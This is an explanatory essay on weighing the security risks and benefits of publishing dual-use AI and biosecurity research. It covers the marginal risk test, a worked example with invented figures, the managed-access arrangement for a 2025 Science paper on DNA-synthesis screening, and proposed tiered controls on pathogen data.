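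How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they read research, what else they would need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector, to improve an attack. Some attackers do read journals. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) report in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. Reading them was not enough to produce the large-scale attack the programme was meant for, which never happened.

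Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone differs for each part of a publication. A new insight matters most to experts who had nearly reached it. Code matters more to less skilled people, because an expert with the paper can rewrite it. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. A group that withholds only its weights may stop a small criminal gang but will hardly slow an intelligence agency. People with modest resources can sometimes rebuild a withheld model, as two master's students at Brown University did when they reproduced GPT-2 and published their version.

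How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether they already know about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws meet all four conditions well. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Publication helps less with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. Publication helps even less in nuclear engineering. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan build bombs without helping anyone protect themselves against them.

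Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles flaws in locks more than flaws in software, because it exploits social habits that are hard to change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the phone relied on people trusting a voice they recognise. Detecting such fakes could mean monitoring calls and sometimes flagging real callers as fake. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news articles, found that after they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

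They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They argue from examples rather than measurements, and the examples date from a time when fake text and speech were the main worries. The software group's model does not fit the pattern well because it finds flaws that programmers can repair, so defenders could gain a great deal from it if they got it early enough.

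### The marginal risk test

A reviewer estimates marginal risk by comparing what a particular attacker could do with and without the publication. The reviewer has to make this comparison separately for the paper, the code, the data and the weights, because they save different attackers different amounts of effort. Writing only that criminals could misuse the research, or that the information is already online, is not enough.

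People disagree about what to count when estimating what would happen if a paper were not published. Shevlane and Dafoe count what attackers could discover for themselves, but not the likelihood that other researchers will soon publish the same thing, or the argument that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

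Without this rule, ten groups close to the same dangerous result could each truthfully claim that the other nine make its own restraint pointless, and all ten would publish. The rule also counters authors and ethics reviewers who excuse a paper because its whole subfield shares its risks. However, a group that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage and protects nobody if the other nine publish. The rule therefore works better for funders and conferences, which can hold many groups to the same standard, than for a single researcher.

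A reviewer who ignored the existing literature altogether could restrict a paper for no benefit, because attackers can already find the same method in a textbook. A reasonable compromise is to consider material that attackers can already use when judging a paper's risk, but not material that somebody might publish next year.

The same comparison applies to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when a large technology company has to prepare the defence, its own researchers may well discover the problem themselves. Publication then adds less to defence than its authors suppose.

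### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminals who had the software group's model would cause $100 million in damage over two years, and that maintainers who had it would prevent $50 million. Without the group's help, criminals have a 40% chance of getting a similar model and maintainers have a 20% chance. For each decision, the added harm is $100 million times the increase in the criminals' chance, and the added defence is $50 million times the increase in the maintainers' chance.

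| Decision | Criminals' chance of having such a model | Added harm | Maintainers' chance | Added defence | Net effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | 40% | $0 | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| Publish only the paper | 55% | $15 million | 30% | $5 million | –$10 million |
| Publish the paper and give managed access to the weights | 60% | $20 million | 80% | $30 million | +$10 million |
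| Publish everything | 100% | $60 million | 100% | $40 million | –$20 million |

With these numbers, managed access is the best choice. Publishing only the paper is worse than publishing nothing, because criminals can afford to rebuild the model more easily than volunteers can. A group that publishes its paper and withholds only the weights may therefore be helping criminals more than volunteers.

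The result depends heavily on the chance of independent rediscovery. If criminals had a 60% chance of getting a similar model anyway, publishing everything would add $40 million of harm and $40 million of defence, which would cancel out. If their chance were 85%, and the paper and managed access together still closed a third of the remaining gap, as in the table, managed access and full publication would each have a net benefit of $25 million. Above 85%, full publication would be better, because restriction would mostly keep the model from maintainers.

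Nobody could estimate these chances to within a few percentage points. The calculation is still useful because it shows which estimate the decision depends on. Two reviewers who disagree about publishing may find that only one of them expects criminals to have such a model within a year, and they can then look for evidence about that.

Averages can also obscure a small risk of disaster. A 1% chance that the model would help someone cause $10 billion in damage would add $100 million to the expected harm, which is more than any other figure in the table. If the chance were 0.01%, it would add only $1 million. Reviewers can rarely distinguish between such small probabilities, so they have to rely more on judgement for the most serious hazards.

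### Choosing a restriction

Atanda and colleagues, who work at the American research organisation RAND, offer a simpler method for biosecurity research. Researchers fill in a short form with their proposal and a longer one within eight weeks of starting work, then repeat both before publication. They score the likelihood and the impact of misuse from 1 to 5. The average scores place the project in a grid with four outcomes:

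- At low risk, the researchers proceed without restrictions.
- At intermediate risk, they publish without the hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive data.
- At high risk, they share the results only with selected people who need them.
- At critical risk, they do not do the research.

In one example from Atanda and colleagues, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for impact falls into the intermediate group, so the researchers would leave out the methods or sensitive data. That is a large loss of replicability for a project with the second-lowest impact score. The grid covers only risk, and managers are supposed to weigh the benefits separately, using the researchers' written answers. Atanda and colleagues also warn that the lowest likelihood score covers both 0.01% and 1%, so the grid is least reliable for rare catastrophes. The forms take about an hour and a half in total,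 which is short enough that a busy group might complete them.

A reviewer cannot choose a restriction from a score alone, because the right choice depends more on what the defenders need. If someone can repair the weakness, delaying publication helps a lot and does little harm. If the danger lies in a separable part, such as a dataset or the weights, the authors can publish everything else and offer that part through managed access. If the danger lies in the idea itself, the reviewer has to choose between publishing and not publishing. The group with the cheaper training method faces this choice because its whole result might fit on one page.

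### How *Science* published a sensitive paper in 2025

On 2 October 2025, *Science* published a paper by Microsoft researchers and colleagues on weaknesses in the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team delayed public disclosure until improvements to the screening were in wide use. The team then had to decide how much of its data and software to release.

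The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the referees had asked for some of the sensitive details.

The authors chose managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive material. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved users sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms.

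Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS and one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast that they considered whether making each item public would change the risk at all. This marginal risk test let them include a lot of information in the final paper that their 2024 preprint had left out. They divided the rest into three tiers according to how much easier each would make an attack, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

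Alexanian expects IBBIS to approve most applicants who have a recognisable employer and a reason for their request. Applicants without an employer can explain why they have none. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material if the risk falls, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

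This arrangement provides a way to get the details to people who need them, which was missing when a US advisory board wanted to redact the H5N1 papers. It has weaknesses, though. One of the paper's authors works for IBBIS, which decides who may check the paper, so an appeal to somebody outside the organisation would be useful. A non-disclosure agreement discourages leaks but cannot reverse one. Few university groups could pay for an endowment.

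The system was also slow to set up. Bruce Wittmann, a co-author, said that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two, but that deciding what to publish and how took from 18 months to nearly two years. The authors hope that others can now copy the system instead of designing their own. Microsoft Research recommends it for sensitive work in any field. It would suit the invented biology test, since the group could place the test's 300 questions with a body like IBBIS.

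Some AI developers already limit who can use their tools. *Terms & Conditions Source Code for Neural Machine Paraphrase Tool (NMPT)* restricts a paraphrasing program, which students could use to plagiarize, to people who sign a promise to use it only for academic research. A signature alone doesn't stop people who are willing to lie. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter access for riskier tools, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and ways of verifying that applicants meet them. It adds that managed access gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

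### Biosecurity data levels

Managed access usually begins after researchers have finished a project. Doni Bloomfield and colleagues want to start earlier, with the data that others will use to train biological AI models. In *Science* in February 2026, they proposed the five Biosecurity Data Levels that Hanke and colleagues use to decide which models need review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the levels and the controls in detail.

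| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use the data | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | People with managed access | Access logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive or escape detection | People with an accredited identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
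| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a specific use | Secure computers that the data never leave |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural forms | People who have passed screening in advance | As at level 3, with further identity checks |

Leaving viral data out of a model's training limits the model only until someone trains it on that data. Developers may therefore be able to release models more freely if researchers can keep the most sensitive data out of general circulation. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed some form of data control.

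The controls would apply only to new data. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, says that removing already public information is unlikely to work, and that most of the data for training future biological models do not exist yet. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that about 1% of biological data would face restrictions.

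Under the proposal, a principal investigator would classify the data by risk before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The board, or a group of its members, would directly review the most worrying types of experiment. Researchers could appeal to an independent body, and the rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants.

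Bloomfield and colleagues designed these rules to avoid the faults of earlier ones. They criticise American policies on dual-use research for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but they define their own levels with the same phrase. They want the board to replace the phrase with objective lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, researchers would have to make much the same forecast as under the American policies.

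Bloomfield and colleagues also base the levels on the assumption that a model needs data on what a virus does, and not only its genetic sequence, to learn the most dangerous skills. This assumption may turn out to be false, and they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If larger models can learn these skills from data at the lower levels, the strictest controls will apply to the wrong data.

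At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY already does this with English health records. Training large AI models this way needs far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues would not let researchers take out the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. Other groups could then repeat the work only by applying to the same facility. One suggested safeguard recognises users by how they type and move the cursor, but it takes months of tracking for each person, so it would not work for newcomers.

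### Open science and irreversible release

Critics of such controls can argue that they would slow the response to a pandemic, when scientists need to share data within hours. A University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues asks, in the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), how it would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But in the first days, when sharing matters most, nobody knows whether an outbreak will be significant. The exception would help only if somebody had the authority to apply it immediately, on weak evidence.

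Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes federal biological data as fragmented, with incompatible agreements at different agencies, and proposes a single tiered system. Such a system could make access easier than it is today. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that American guidance on federally funded data already calls for both openness and the protection of sensitive data.

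These costs fall hardest on small institutions. A three-person laboratory may lack the lawyers and engineers that a large university has to negotiate data agreements and run secure computers. Among defenders, a major software company would easily get access to the software group's model, but a volunteer who maintains an old program might never apply. NTI makes equitable access one of its two main principles, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform. Without that money, their system would favour institutions that already have more resources.

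Wasil and colleagues, however, point out that nobody can undo a release. This matters most when the possible harm is catastrophic, but damage that occurs while defenders wait is also irreversible. In the worked example, keeping the model from maintainers would forgo as much as $40 million of protection, and a later release would not recover the losses.

Whether to restrict access depends on who the defenders are and how soon attackers will catch up. Relatively few people need data on how to make a pandemic virus worse, a screening process can identify them, and a mistake could kill millions. Restricting such data is justified as long as governments pay for small laboratories to take part and decisions come quickly. Thousands of scattered volunteers need access to a tool that finds ordinary software flaws, and criminals may soon have something similar, so a short head start for maintainers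 makes more sense than a permanent restriction. A reviewer who recommends a restriction should set a date on which it ends unless somebody can show that it is still needed.
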